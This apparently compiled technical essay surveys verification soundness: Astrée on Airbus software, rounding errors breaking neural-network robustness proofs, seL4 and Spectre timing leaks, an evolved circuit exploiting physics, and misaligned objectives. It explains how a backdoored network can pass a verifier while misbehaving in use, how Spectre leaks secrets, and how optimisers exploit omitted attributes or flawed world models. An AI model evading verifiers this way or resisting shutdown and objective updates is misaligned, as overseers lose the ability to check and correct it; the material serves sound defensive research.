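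The real outputs stay bounded because of a relation between them. Let s be the last output, t the one before, and

q = s² − 1.5st + 0.7t²

Without new input, the next output is 1.5s − 0.7t. Substituting this into the formula shows that each pass multiplies q by exactly 0.7. Both outputs must be small when q is small, so they shrink toward zero, and bounded inputs can't push them beyond a fixed limit.

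A limit on q restricts s and t to an ellipse. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) lists elliptical constraints among the main new features of its analyser, Astrée. For the complete example, including the inputs, Astrée bounds the output between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

### Flight control on the Airbus A340

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in November 2001. Two years later, it automatically proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC, with no false alarms.

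Airbus applied Astrée to the A380's software at the end of 2004, a few months before the aircraft's first flight. In a talk, Cousot (2007) put the A380's flight-control program at a million lines. According to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012), Astrée reached zero false alarms on Airbus control software of up to this size within a few hours.

Having zero false alarms matters because somebody has to investigate every alarm. According to the École Normale Supérieure, analysers that accept any C program typically give false alarms on 10 to 20 per cent of basic operations. Even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that at a rate of 5 per cent, checking the alarms by hand for a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

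They started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that almost every alarm was false. They traced sample alarms back to their causes, then made an abstract step more precise or added a new kind of relation. A single change often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms. Specialists made these changes by hand, whereas Clarke and colleagues' chip checker splits abstract states automatically for the same purpose. These changes don't weaken the proof as long as each new abstract step is still sound, but suppressing the alarms would.

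The method succeeded on a narrow family of programs. A tool generates most of their code from engineers' diagrams, and they avoid features that are hard to analyse, such as functions that call themselves. A successor, AstréeA, targets software that runs several tasks in parallel, which is harder to analyse. ANR's *INS*, a page from the French research funding agency, reports that after four years AstréeA could analyse an Airbus program of 1.6 million lines in full but still raised many alarms. The analysis is therefore sound but does not prove that the program is free of errors.

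Astrée checks only that the code never does something undefined or forbidden, so a program without run-time errors can still move the rudder the wrong way. The proof also relies on the users' figures for the range of values each sensor can deliver and the longest time the system will run. If a faulty sensor delivers a value outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies. Because Astrée analyses the C code, the compiler and the processor also have to carry out that code as the analysis assumes.

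### How the analysis covers rounding

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers as *floating-point* numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The gaps between neighbouring values widen as the numbers get larger.

Another of the École Normale Supérieure's examples starts with 1,125,899,973,951,488. The program adds 1 to this number and subtracts 1 from it, stores both results as 32-bit floating-point numbers and takes the difference. The exact answer is 2, but the program prints 134,217,728. At this size, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 134,217,728 apart, and the starting number is exactly halfway between two of them, so the larger result rounds up and the smaller one rounds down.

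Rounding errors follow a simple rule. Let r be the exact result of an operation and r̂ the number that the computer stores. Unless the result is too large to store,

|r̂ − r| ≤ ε|r| + η

For 32-bit numbers rounded to the nearest value, ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The other term, η, is below 10⁻⁴⁵ and matters only for results very close to zero. In the example, the rule allows an error of about 67 million in each stored number, and so a difference of anything up to about 134 million. The printed answer is within this range.

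*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes how an analyser can build on this in three steps, proposed by the computer scientist Antoine Miné. First, the analyser treats each operation as exact, followed by an unknown error within a stated bound. This turns a program with one outcome into one with many possible outcomes, including the actual one. Next, the analyser can apply descriptions designed for exact real numbers, such as octagons. Finally, because the analyser also runs on a computer, its own calculations must err on the safe side. For intervals, this means rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, which engineers call *outward rounding*.

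The first step also lets an analyser simplify formulas safely. Suppose x is between 0 and 10 and the program computes x − 0.25x. Interval arithmetic gives [−2.5, 10]. *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors* describes how to rewrite such an expression as a linear formula with explicit errors, here 0.75x plus a tiny rounding term, which bounds the result between 0 and about 7.5000005. If the rewriting fails, the analyser returns to plain intervals, which are less precise but still sound. *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* confirms that Astrée's octagon and filter descriptions rely on this rewriting.

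### Neural networks that failed after a proof

A tiny change to an image can make a neural network label it differently. Researchers have therefore built verifiers that try to prove a network *robust* for a given image, meaning that every image within a set distance of it gets the same label. Here the coarse variable is the list of label scores the network would compute in exact arithmetic. The fine-grained state is the list an actual chip computes, and the harm is a wrong label.

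MIPVerify is a *complete* verifier, designed either to prove robustness or to produce an image that disproves it. It translates the network into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables and passes them to a general-purpose solver. The method would be correct if the network and the solver used exact arithmetic, but both round their results.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested how rounding errors affect the guarantee. They trained one small network to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) and another to recognise objects in small photos (CIFAR10). For each network, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had verified as robust and dimmed them until they only just passed verification. They then searched within the permitted distance of each dimmed image for an image that the network labelled differently when actually run.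 They repeated the search for five ways of running the same network in PyTorch, a popular software library.

| How PyTorch ran the network | Digits: proofs broken, of 32 | Photos: proofs broken, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix method | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix method | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, second method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

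In all, Jia and Rinard broke 82 of the 320 proofs. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of the failures. The network's weights were the same in every row, so the differences come from the order and form of the calculations.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier accepted, where a rounding error of less than a millionth could change the label. Such images would hardly ever arise by chance, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of verified images are unsafe in ordinary use. But people want proofs of robustness as protection against attackers, and an attacker can search for these images too.

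*Incomplete* verifiers are more like Astrée, because they over-approximate the network's scores and sometimes reach no verdict. Jia and Rinard tested one, CROWN, on the digits. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the dimmed ones, so its loose bounds happened to protect against rounding errors in this test. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, CROWN declared it robust even though it changed its label under all five ways of running it. CROWN's bounds, unlike Astrée's, did not cover the arithmetic that the computer performed.

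Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also assumed an attacker who supplies the network, and produced a much larger failure. They added a hidden switch, or *backdoor*, to a digit classifier. When an image contained a certain pattern, the network gave the digit after the correct one. The altered network classified 98.11 per cent of normal test images correctly, the same as the original.

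MIPVerify calculated that a permitted change could make the backdoored network mislabel 4.38 per cent of the test images, the same figure as for the original network. The correct figure was 100 per cent, because a permitted change to any of the images could trigger the backdoor. In separate tests on a simpler network, MIPVerify gave the wrong answer with each of three different solvers.

The network and the verifier both used 64-bit numbers, and the failure came from the order of the additions. In this format, 10²⁰ + 2,020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart and the 2,020 is lost in rounding. The same sum in the order 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2,020 gives 2,020. A designer can therefore build a network whose behaviour in use differs from its behaviour in the verifier by as much as the designer likes.

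### Proofs for the arithmetic that runs

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying robustness up to a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that this margin is large enough. A network can multiply its scores, and the rounding errors in them, by any factor its designer chooses.

Calculating more precisely in the verifier doesn't solve the problem either. Zombori and colleagues point out that a network could then contain a rounding error that occurs in use but not in the more precise calculation. A verifier with no rounding at all would be valid only for a network that also computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered exact computation.

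To defend against their own attack, Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight in the network by up to about a billionth of its size. This takes little computation and did not change the network's accuracy. In about half of all cases, the change disables the backdoor for good. In a case where the backdoor still worked, the verifier detected it for 98.3 per cent of the test images. Approving the altered network instead of the original would therefore be safer, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

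Outward rounding is a more general solution, and some incomplete verifiers already use it. Jia and Rinard think that it is more practical for complete verifiers than exact arithmetic. The verifier has to cover every order of addition that the chip might use, and there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers. Fortunately, one standard bound covers them all. If a computer adds x₁ to xₙ in any order, then, barring overflow,

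|error| ≤ (n − 1) × ε × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

For 64-bit numbers, ε is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the bound for the sum of 10²⁰, 2,020 and −10²⁰ allows an error of about 44,000 in either direction. The range of allowed results includes both 0 and 2,020, so a verifier using this bound would have to consider both positions of the backdoor's switch.

This approach loses precision. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100. With 32-bit numbers, the bound is about 0.006, which is small enough for many proofs. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that some AI chips use, ε is about 0.004 and the bound is about 390. If the chip also did its additions in this format, the verifier could prove almost nothing about the neuron.

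Designers can instead change the network so that rounding has no effect. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the accumulated error is always below 0.005, rounding each result to the nearest hundredth recovers the exact answer on any chip. Jia and Rinard describe this approach, called *quantisation*. In its most extreme form, the weights and signals take only two values, and exact verification is possible. They note that researchers know much less about training robust networks of this kind.

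Even a verifier that handles rounding correctly covers only the implementations it models. Jia and Rinard recommend specifying which implementations a verifier's results apply to, because switching to the Winograd method or to a chip with lower precision can invalidate a proof. For example, a network could pass a sound check of its 32-bit version and still assign different labels on a chip that uses 16-bit arithmetic.

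This condition is easier to meet in an aircraft, where the manufacturer chooses the flight computer and compiler and can keep both fixed. A company that runs a neural network in a data centre may move it to a new type of graphics card without changing its weights. Zombori and colleagues add that some parallel hardware doesn't fix the order of additions, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same image on the same machine.

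## A verified operating-system kernel and timing leaks in the processor

Some features of a processor, unlike rounding, affect only how long a program takes and not its results. Those differences in timing can be enough to reveal an encryption key to another program on the same machine.

An operating system's kernel has full control of the hardware and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved that its code matches a mathematical specification. In their proofs, the coarse variable is the contents of memory and of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. The fine-grained state also includes the processor's caches and everything else that affects its speed. The harm to be prevented is one program obtaining another's secret. The proofs rule this out only if they cover everything the first program can observe.

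### The refinement proof

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, verified 8,700 lines of C code. They wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does in response to each request or interruption, and proved that the code *refines* it. For every starting state and every sequence of events,

runs of the code ⊆ runs of the specification

The specification is therefore a sound abstraction of the code.

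The proof works one step at a time. Let R be a relation that matches states of the code with states of the specification. For example, a queue might be a plain list in the specification and a chain of memory addresses in the code, and R would match them only if they contained the same items in the same order. Suppose a code state s matches a specification state σ, and the code can move from s to s′. Klein and colleagues had to show that the specification can then move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. Repeating this argument covers runs of any length.

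Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, one of which is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. The whole proof has 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C, and took around 25 person-years.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. The proof allows user programs to make any change to memory they can access, so it covers malicious programs too. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the code merely has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third of the size and uses simpler concepts, which makes it easier to analyse.

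The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the binary code also matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on the processors that proof covers. The hardware is still assumed to be correct.

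### A correct implementation that leaks

Suppose a specification allows a program to output 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. The specification permits four runs, one for each combination of secret and output. An observer who sees the output cannot rule out either value of the secret.

An implementation that always outputs the secret, which is either 0 or 1, has only two runs, one for each value. The specification permits both runs, so this implementation refines it, but anyone who sees the output knows the secret.

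A rule that the output must never be 2 still holds after this change. Such a rule is a *safety property*, which forbids individual runs. If none of the specification's runs breaks the rule, no subset of them does either. Confidentiality depends on comparing runs. An output of 0 reveals nothing only if the program could also have produced it with the other secret, so removing that other run creates the leak.

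Most of the possible refinements leak. An implementation must allow at least one output for each secret, which leaves nine possible sets of runs, and only three of them allow the same outputs for both secrets. Even then, an implementation can be unsafe if the output probabilities depend on the secret. A program that outputs the secret 99 times in 100 and the opposite bit otherwise still has all four runs, but an observer can guess the secret with 99 per cent accuracy.

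### Hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009; journal version 2010) gives a general account of this problem, with a similar example of a secret bit. Let T be the set of a system's runs and P the set of runs that a rule accepts. The system obeys an ordinary rule when T ⊆ P, so any system whose runs are a subset of T obeys it too. A *hyperproperty* H is a collection of acceptable sets of runs, and the system obeys it when T ∈ H. Refinement preserves H exactly when H is *subset-closed*, meaning that if H contains a set of runs, it also contains every subset of that set.

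A limit on an average can be a hyperproperty. Suppose a service must respond within 1 second on average over all its runs. If it has two runs, one taking 0.2 seconds and the other 1.8, the average is 1 second and the service meets the limit. A refinement that keeps only the slow run breaks the limit, even though the specification allowed that run.

Some definitions of confidentiality are subset-closed. *Observational determinism* requires that any two runs that look the same to an ordinary user at the start keep looking the same. Removing runs can't violate this rule. But the rule also forbids harmless variation. It would reject the specification in the secret-bit example, which lets the user see either 0 or 1, but accept a program that always outputs 0.

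Engineers can check many such rules by running two copies of a system side by side, so that a rule comparing two runs becomes an ordinary rule about the pair. Kushner and colleagues did this by giving two copies of a glucose predictor slightly different insulin doses. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends the technique to a larger class of hyperproperties.

Some secrecy rules, such as "the program never sends its key over the network", concern single runs rather than comparisons between runs, so ordinary refinement preserves them. Arquint, Kishor and colleagues (2025), in *The Secrets Must Not Flow*, used refinement to carry secrecy guarantees for encryption keys from a protocol model to an Amazon program with more than 100,000 lines of code. They verified about 1 per cent of it in detail, in less than three person-months. Automatic analysis checked that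 the rest never used secret data in its inputs or outputs. The attacker in this kind of model controls the network but doesn't time the processor.

### Removing choices from the specification

In 2011, Sewell and colleagues proved *integrity* for seL4, meaning that programs can change only what their permissions allow. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added a proof about information flow. It groups programs into *domains*, which a security policy keeps apart, and compares two possible states of the machine.

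Murray and colleagues proved that if two states of the system look the same to domain p and to the scheduler, which decides which domain runs next, they still look the same to p after one step. If the policy allows the running domain to send information to p, the proof also requires the states to look the same to the running domain. Applying this result to each step in turn shows that p can't use the parts of the machine included in the model to learn anything the policy forbids, however long the system runs.

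The verification team chose a form of confidentiality that refinement preserves, so they could prove it for the specification and transfer it to the C code. This meant the specification couldn't leave open any choice whose result a program could see, because an implementation might use a secret to make that choice. Removing these choices took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

Klein and colleagues deliberately left behaviour unspecified in their hardware model so that the proof would rely on as few facts about the hardware as possible. This is usually cautious, but it can hide a leak when the proof is about confidentiality.

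The proof also exposed a problem with deleting objects. seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so a program that gives up its own permission could find out whether another domain still has one. Murray and colleagues solved this by requiring a spare copy of every permission that crosses a domain boundary, stored where no program can reach it. They also require that devices can't write directly to memory and that all interrupts except the timer's are disabled. These conditions restrict how people can use the kernel, and someone has to check them in each installation.

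### Spectre and Meltdown

A *cache* is a small memory that holds recently used data. Programs get the same values with or without it, but reading from the cache is much faster than reading from main memory. Processors also *speculate*. If the next instruction depends on a check that isn't finished, the processor guesses the outcome and continues. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results computed since the guess.

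Researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks in January 2018. In one form of Spectre, a trusted routine returns an item from a list after checking that the requested position is on the list. The attacker makes many valid requests, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then asks for a position far beyond the end of the list, where a secret byte is stored. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret and uses it to choose one of 256 entries in another table. The check fails and the processor discards the values, but the chosen entry stays in the cache. The attacker times a read of each entry, and the fast one reveals the secret byte. Without noise, 32 such attempts would reveal a 32-byte key.

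Meltdown did not need such a routine, because a program on the affected processors could try to read the kernel's memory directly, and the value there could affect the cache before the processor stopped the program.

In the Spectre example, the cache can end up in 256 different states, but the registers and main memory have the same contents in all of them, so in the fibre test these states share one coarse value. The proof of functional correctness concerns only that value, and it still held because the processor had discarded the speculative results. The proof about information flow also remained mathematically valid, but it did not cover what the attacker was measuring.

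In 2013, Murray and colleagues wrote that timing channels through shared caches certainly existed in seL4 and that their theorem did not cover them. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the hardware model is known not to capture every way information can leak. Heiser's 2019 talk *Time Protection* distinguishes timing channels, a "known unknown" for decades, from speculation, which had been an "unknown unknown". Few people foresaw that speculation would let attackers extract data that a program was never meant to use.

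The model could also miss leaks that don't involve time. As Murray and colleagues point out, a new processor might have extra registers that the kernel never reads and doesn't clear when it switches domains. One program could leave a message there for the next, and the proof might still hold.

### Time protection

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, argue that a kernel should stop one domain's activity from affecting another's speed, just as it already protects memory. They built mechanisms for this into an experimental version of seL4. The table gives their five requirements.

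| Source of the leak | How information could leak | What the kernel must do |
|---|---|---|
| Caches and predictors inside a core | Earlier use changes the next domain's speed | Clear them at every switch, or divide them if the hardware allows |
| The kernel's own code and data | One domain's requests leave traces in the cache | Give each domain its own copy |
| Kernel data that domains still share | Access times depend on earlier use | Make access predictable enough to prevent leaks |
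| Clearing the cache | It takes longer if more data has changed | Always wait for the longest possible time |
| Interrupts | One domain can time an interrupt to disturb another | Disable or divide them |

Large caches take too long to clear, so the kernel divides them by *page colouring*. Each block of main memory, or page, can occupy only certain parts of the cache, which engineers call its colour. The number of colours is

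S ÷ (w × P)

where S is the size of the cache, w the number of places in which it can store any one item, and P the size of a page. A cache of 1,024 kilobytes with 16 places per item and 4-kilobyte pages has 16 colours. If two domains get eight colours each, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. The drawback is that domains can no longer share pages, so the system may need more memory.

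Time protection lets the processor speculate, but aims to prevent speculation in one domain from leaving a trace that another domain can measure. It therefore can't protect a secret from an attacker in the same domain.

Ge and colleagues tested their version on Intel-type and Arm processors and report that it removed timing channels as far as the hardware allowed, with low overhead. Their evidence comes from measurement because they considered a proof for a realistic system beyond the formal methods of the time. Ge (2019) concludes in *Principled elimination of microarchitectural timing channels through operating-system enforced time protection* that the approach depends on manufacturers providing ways to clear all the shared state. In April 2024, the approach was still experimental and not part of the main version of seL4.

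Cores also share the connections to memory, so one program can slow another by using them heavily. Common processors had no adequate way to divide this capacity. To stop a malicious program from signalling to another, Ge and colleagues therefore have to assume that only one domain runs at a time. In a cloud data centre, they allow domains to run simultaneously but try to prevent only leaks from unwitting victims.

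Murray and colleagues argued that ordinary hardware can't fully exclude timing channels, so the best option is to slow them down according to the risk. Slowing a leak can be enough to protect large secrets, but even at one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes. Ge and colleagues say that taking away programs' clocks is also impractical, except in very restricted systems.

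### Contracts between hardware and software

The instruction set is already a contract between a processor's manufacturer and programmers. It specifies the result of each instruction but leaves out caches, because they don't affect results. Several research groups have proposed contracts that also specify what an attacker may learn.

For each run of a program, such a contract gives a list of permitted observations, such as the memory addresses that the program reads. The hardware must satisfy a rule about pairs of runs:

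same list of permitted observations ⇒ same observations by the attacker

The programmer then has to prove that no secret affects the list. A program that uses a secret byte to choose a table entry fails, because the address depends on the byte. A program that reads all 256 entries in a fixed order and keeps the right one can pass, though it does far more work.

To cover Spectre, the list must include addresses that the processor reads after a wrong guess. If it doesn't, the chip breaks the contract and the programmer's proof offers no protection, because the proof only shows that a program is safe on chips that keep the contract. Outsiders usually can't see the full design of a commercial chip, so they have to rely on testing, which may reveal a violation but can't rule one out.

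### Refinement on several cores

Ordinary refinement can also miss leaks in software that runs on several cores. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a kernel that counts attempts to send messages. It adds 1 to the recipient's counter, checks whether the policy allows the message, and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. The counter then has its original value, so a proof that compares only the states before and after the request finds no leak. But a program on another core can read the counter before the subtraction and learn that someone tried to send a message.

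The method requires every small step of the code either to change nothing that any program can observe or to match a step in the specification, performed by the same program with the same visible effect. Adding 1 to the counter does neither, because the change is visible and the specification has no matching step. Each program must also be able to tell two states of the code apart exactly when it can tell apart the matching states of the specification. If the specification is secure, meeting these conditions proves that the code is too.

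Sun and colleagues applied the method to message passing under ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs separate. They found that two hidden channels known from the single-core version also exist in the multicore version, and they proved a revised design secure. They report that the extra work was small compared with an ordinary refinement proof.

Their model leaves out time and treats the order in which programs run as unpredictable and independent of secrets. It requires the hardware to carry out each small step as described, but the time a step takes can vary. The proof therefore covers what programs running simultaneously on different cores can learn from memory. To stop those programs from also signalling through timing, Ge and colleagues would have to run them one after another.

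## An evolved circuit that relied on physics outside its digital model

An attacker who times a processor's cache deliberately looks for physical effects that the programmer's model leaves out. An automatic search can unintentionally produce designs that depend on such effects, because it tries many designs and keeps the ones that work. This happened in the 1990s at the University of Sussex, where Adrian Thompson used a program to design a circuit on a real chip.

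Engineers usually describe such a chip by its digital state, a 0 or 1 for each component, which is the coarse variable here. The fine-grained state includes every voltage, stored charge and temperature on the chip. The harm is an output that the digital description doesn't predict. That description matches the chip's physical behavior only if the circuit follows certain design rules, which Thompson deliberately didn't impose.

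### Two tones and no clock

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a 10 × 10 corner of a chip with 64 × 64 logic cells that software can reconfigure. A string of 1,800 bits set each cell's function and its connections to its neighbours. The input was a square wave of either 1 or 10 kilohertz, and the output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

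A circuit with a clock could count ticks during each wave, but Thompson provided no clock or external timing components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the waves last 100,000 nanoseconds or more, and many people thought the task impossible.

The search started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings, favoring high scorers. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By generation 3,500 the best circuit was nearly perfect, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes in its output had disappeared. Thompson chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one, after two to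 three weeks of computing.

Earlier attempts had failed because their score recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1. Scoring by average voltage rewarded small improvements, so details that the digital model leaves out were already guiding the search.

### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values one by one and left each fixed if performance didn't suffer. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no chain of connections that could affect the output. Fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, although none of its neighbours used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that such cells acted through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

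The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees that the chip had been exposed to during the search, centred on 31 degrees Celsius. At 43 degrees, the output for the higher tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and at 23.5 degrees, the output for the lower tone briefly jumped to 5 volts. The circuit could measure time only through the behaviour of its own components, which changes with heat.

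When Thompson loaded the same string into another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. The circuit also performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip. In the digital model all these copies are the same circuit, so they belong to one fibre, but they behaved differently.

### The rules that make the digital model sound

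A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input strongly, which normally pushes the output close to one of two voltages. Suppose each gate treats anything below 1.5 volts as 0 and anything above 3.5 as 1, and its output settles within half a volt of 0 or 5. Noise of up to 1 volt on the wire to the next gate then can't change the bit that gate receives. The next gate produces a clean level, so noise doesn't build up along a chain of gates as a disturbance can along a line of cars.

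Gates also need time to settle. If a signal passes through ten gates and each takes 5 nanoseconds, the result is ready after 50 nanoseconds. With a clock that ticks every 60 nanoseconds, the circuit reads only settled values. For the same reason, designers let a gate's output feed back to its own input only at clock ticks or under similar coordination.

Under these rules, all voltage patterns that represent the same 0s and 1s lead to the same next 0s and 1s. This meets the first section's condition for an exact coarse model, but only in the region of states where the rules apply. Thompson's circuit had many feedback loops and no clock, so it could operate outside that region. At generation 220, for example, the best circuit's output wavered slightly below the normal level for 1, faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1.

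Thompson explains that human designers accept such rules because they would otherwise have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. A conventional circuit, which follows these rules, would probably need much more of the chip for this task. But the rules are easy to check. A program could have rejected the evolved circuit for its unclocked feedback loops without anyone understanding how it distinguished the tones.

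*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a second experiment, a search for a ten-transistor circuit that would oscillate at 25 kilohertz. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. In some others, the circuit used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers. It scored well because those signals stayed steady during the brief test. Even the working oscillators failed in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only the interactions its author has thought to include.

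### Objectives that leave things out

Thompson's score didn't reward heat tolerance, and the final circuit had little of it outside the temperature range it was exposed to during evolution. This looks like neglect, since nothing in the experiment shows that heat tolerance would have made the circuit worse at telling tones apart. Optimisation is more likely to damage something the objective omits when improving the score takes resources that the omitted thing needs.

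In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove when this competition becomes harmful. In their model, people value L attributes of the world, and a machine optimises an objective that includes only some of them. Raising any attribute increases true utility but also uses more of a limited resource, so lowering an omitted attribute always frees some of that resource for the others. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

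Their example is a content recommendation service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The table shows one possible path when the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality and no attribute can fall below zero.

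| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6 | 18.6 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective improves throughout, while true utility rises and then falls. The loss is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, much as a minimum temperature limited the hottest room in the office. For utility to fall without limit, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. People's values and the resource must also be such that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or worse than u. This holds, for example, if utility and resource use are each sums of separate terms for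 the attributes, each attribute's gain in utility per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows, and raising any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

The assumption that everything competes is strong. Allowance trading moved sulphur emissions towards people because cutting emissions was more expensive near them. If the costs had been reversed, trading would have moved emissions away from people.

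Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer three remedies. In one, the machine holds every omitted attribute fixed, so any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody can list all the attributes.

Alternatively, a person can update the objective at regular intervals, or switch the machine off. The objective should then contain the attributes with the greatest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. At the start of the example, these are revenue (0.25) and quality (0.125), while the other two are at about 0.08. Midway, all four are equal at 0.1, and the person should switch the machine off. The guarantee holds only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and doesn't prevent them. If the machine could be wasteful, it could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would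 be to switch it off at once.

Their last remedy combines the two. At each update, the machine trades only between the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest fixed. If utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex, this leads to the best possible state. In practice, someone must know how much well-being matters at each moment, but the designers may have left well-being out because it was hard to measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the work among proposals to limit optimisation power.

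### World models that reverse rankings

Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip, so simulator errors couldn't affect the search. When engineers search inside a world model instead, a plan can score well just because the model is wrong.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this as a reversal of rankings. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its value J is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Let T be the way the world really behaves and T′ the model. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, with

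J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In the first case, policies can be non-stationary, meaning they can change with time as well as with the state of the world. Every pair T and T′ is then exploitable unless the two rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value.

The result also holds for any set that contains a policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. If a small change raises the policy's value under T and lowers it under T′, then T and T′ rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that if no small change anywhere in the set does this, T and T′ rank all the policies identically. Restricting the search to good policies doesn't help, because the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best still has room for small changes. A short list of policies can avoid such reversals, however. If the model's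 estimate of a policy's value is never wrong by more than B, it can't reverse the order of two policies whose estimated values differ by more than 2B.

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also defines a pair as *ε-exploitable* only if both inequalities hold by more than ε. Let rewards be between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that T and T′ give to any event at the next step. If a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ, the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ). No ε-exploitation is possible as long as this horizon is at most

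H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] ÷ 2

For example, a machine earns 1 point per step until it breaks down. One of its two gears is safe and the other has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it at each step, but the model swaps the two, so δ is 0.01. For ε = 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400) ÷ 2 = 11 steps. At that horizon the safe gear is worth 11 points and the other 10, so the model reverses the ranking of two gears whose values differ by exactly 1 point. At a horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50. Keeping the reversal to 1 point at a horizon of 101 would require a model a hundred times more accurate, with δ = 0.0001.

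Any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same δ, but a particular model can do much better than this worst case. For one pair of models in the paper, the theorem allows a reversal of up to 8.8 points, while the largest actual reversal is 0.66 points.

These theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't directly cover continuous voltages. They also assume that the world and the model have the same states and differ only in how one state leads to the next. The digital model of Thompson's chip was wrong in a more basic way, because it had no variables for the voltages and temperatures that the circuit depended on.

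### Why a conservative bound can survive a search

A verifier can enforce a safety limit without ranking plans correctly. Suppose plan A would do 3 units of harm and plan B 5, and the verifier gives upper bounds of 9 for A and 6 for B. If the limit is 7, the verifier rejects A, the less harmful plan, and approves B, but B's harm is still within the limit.

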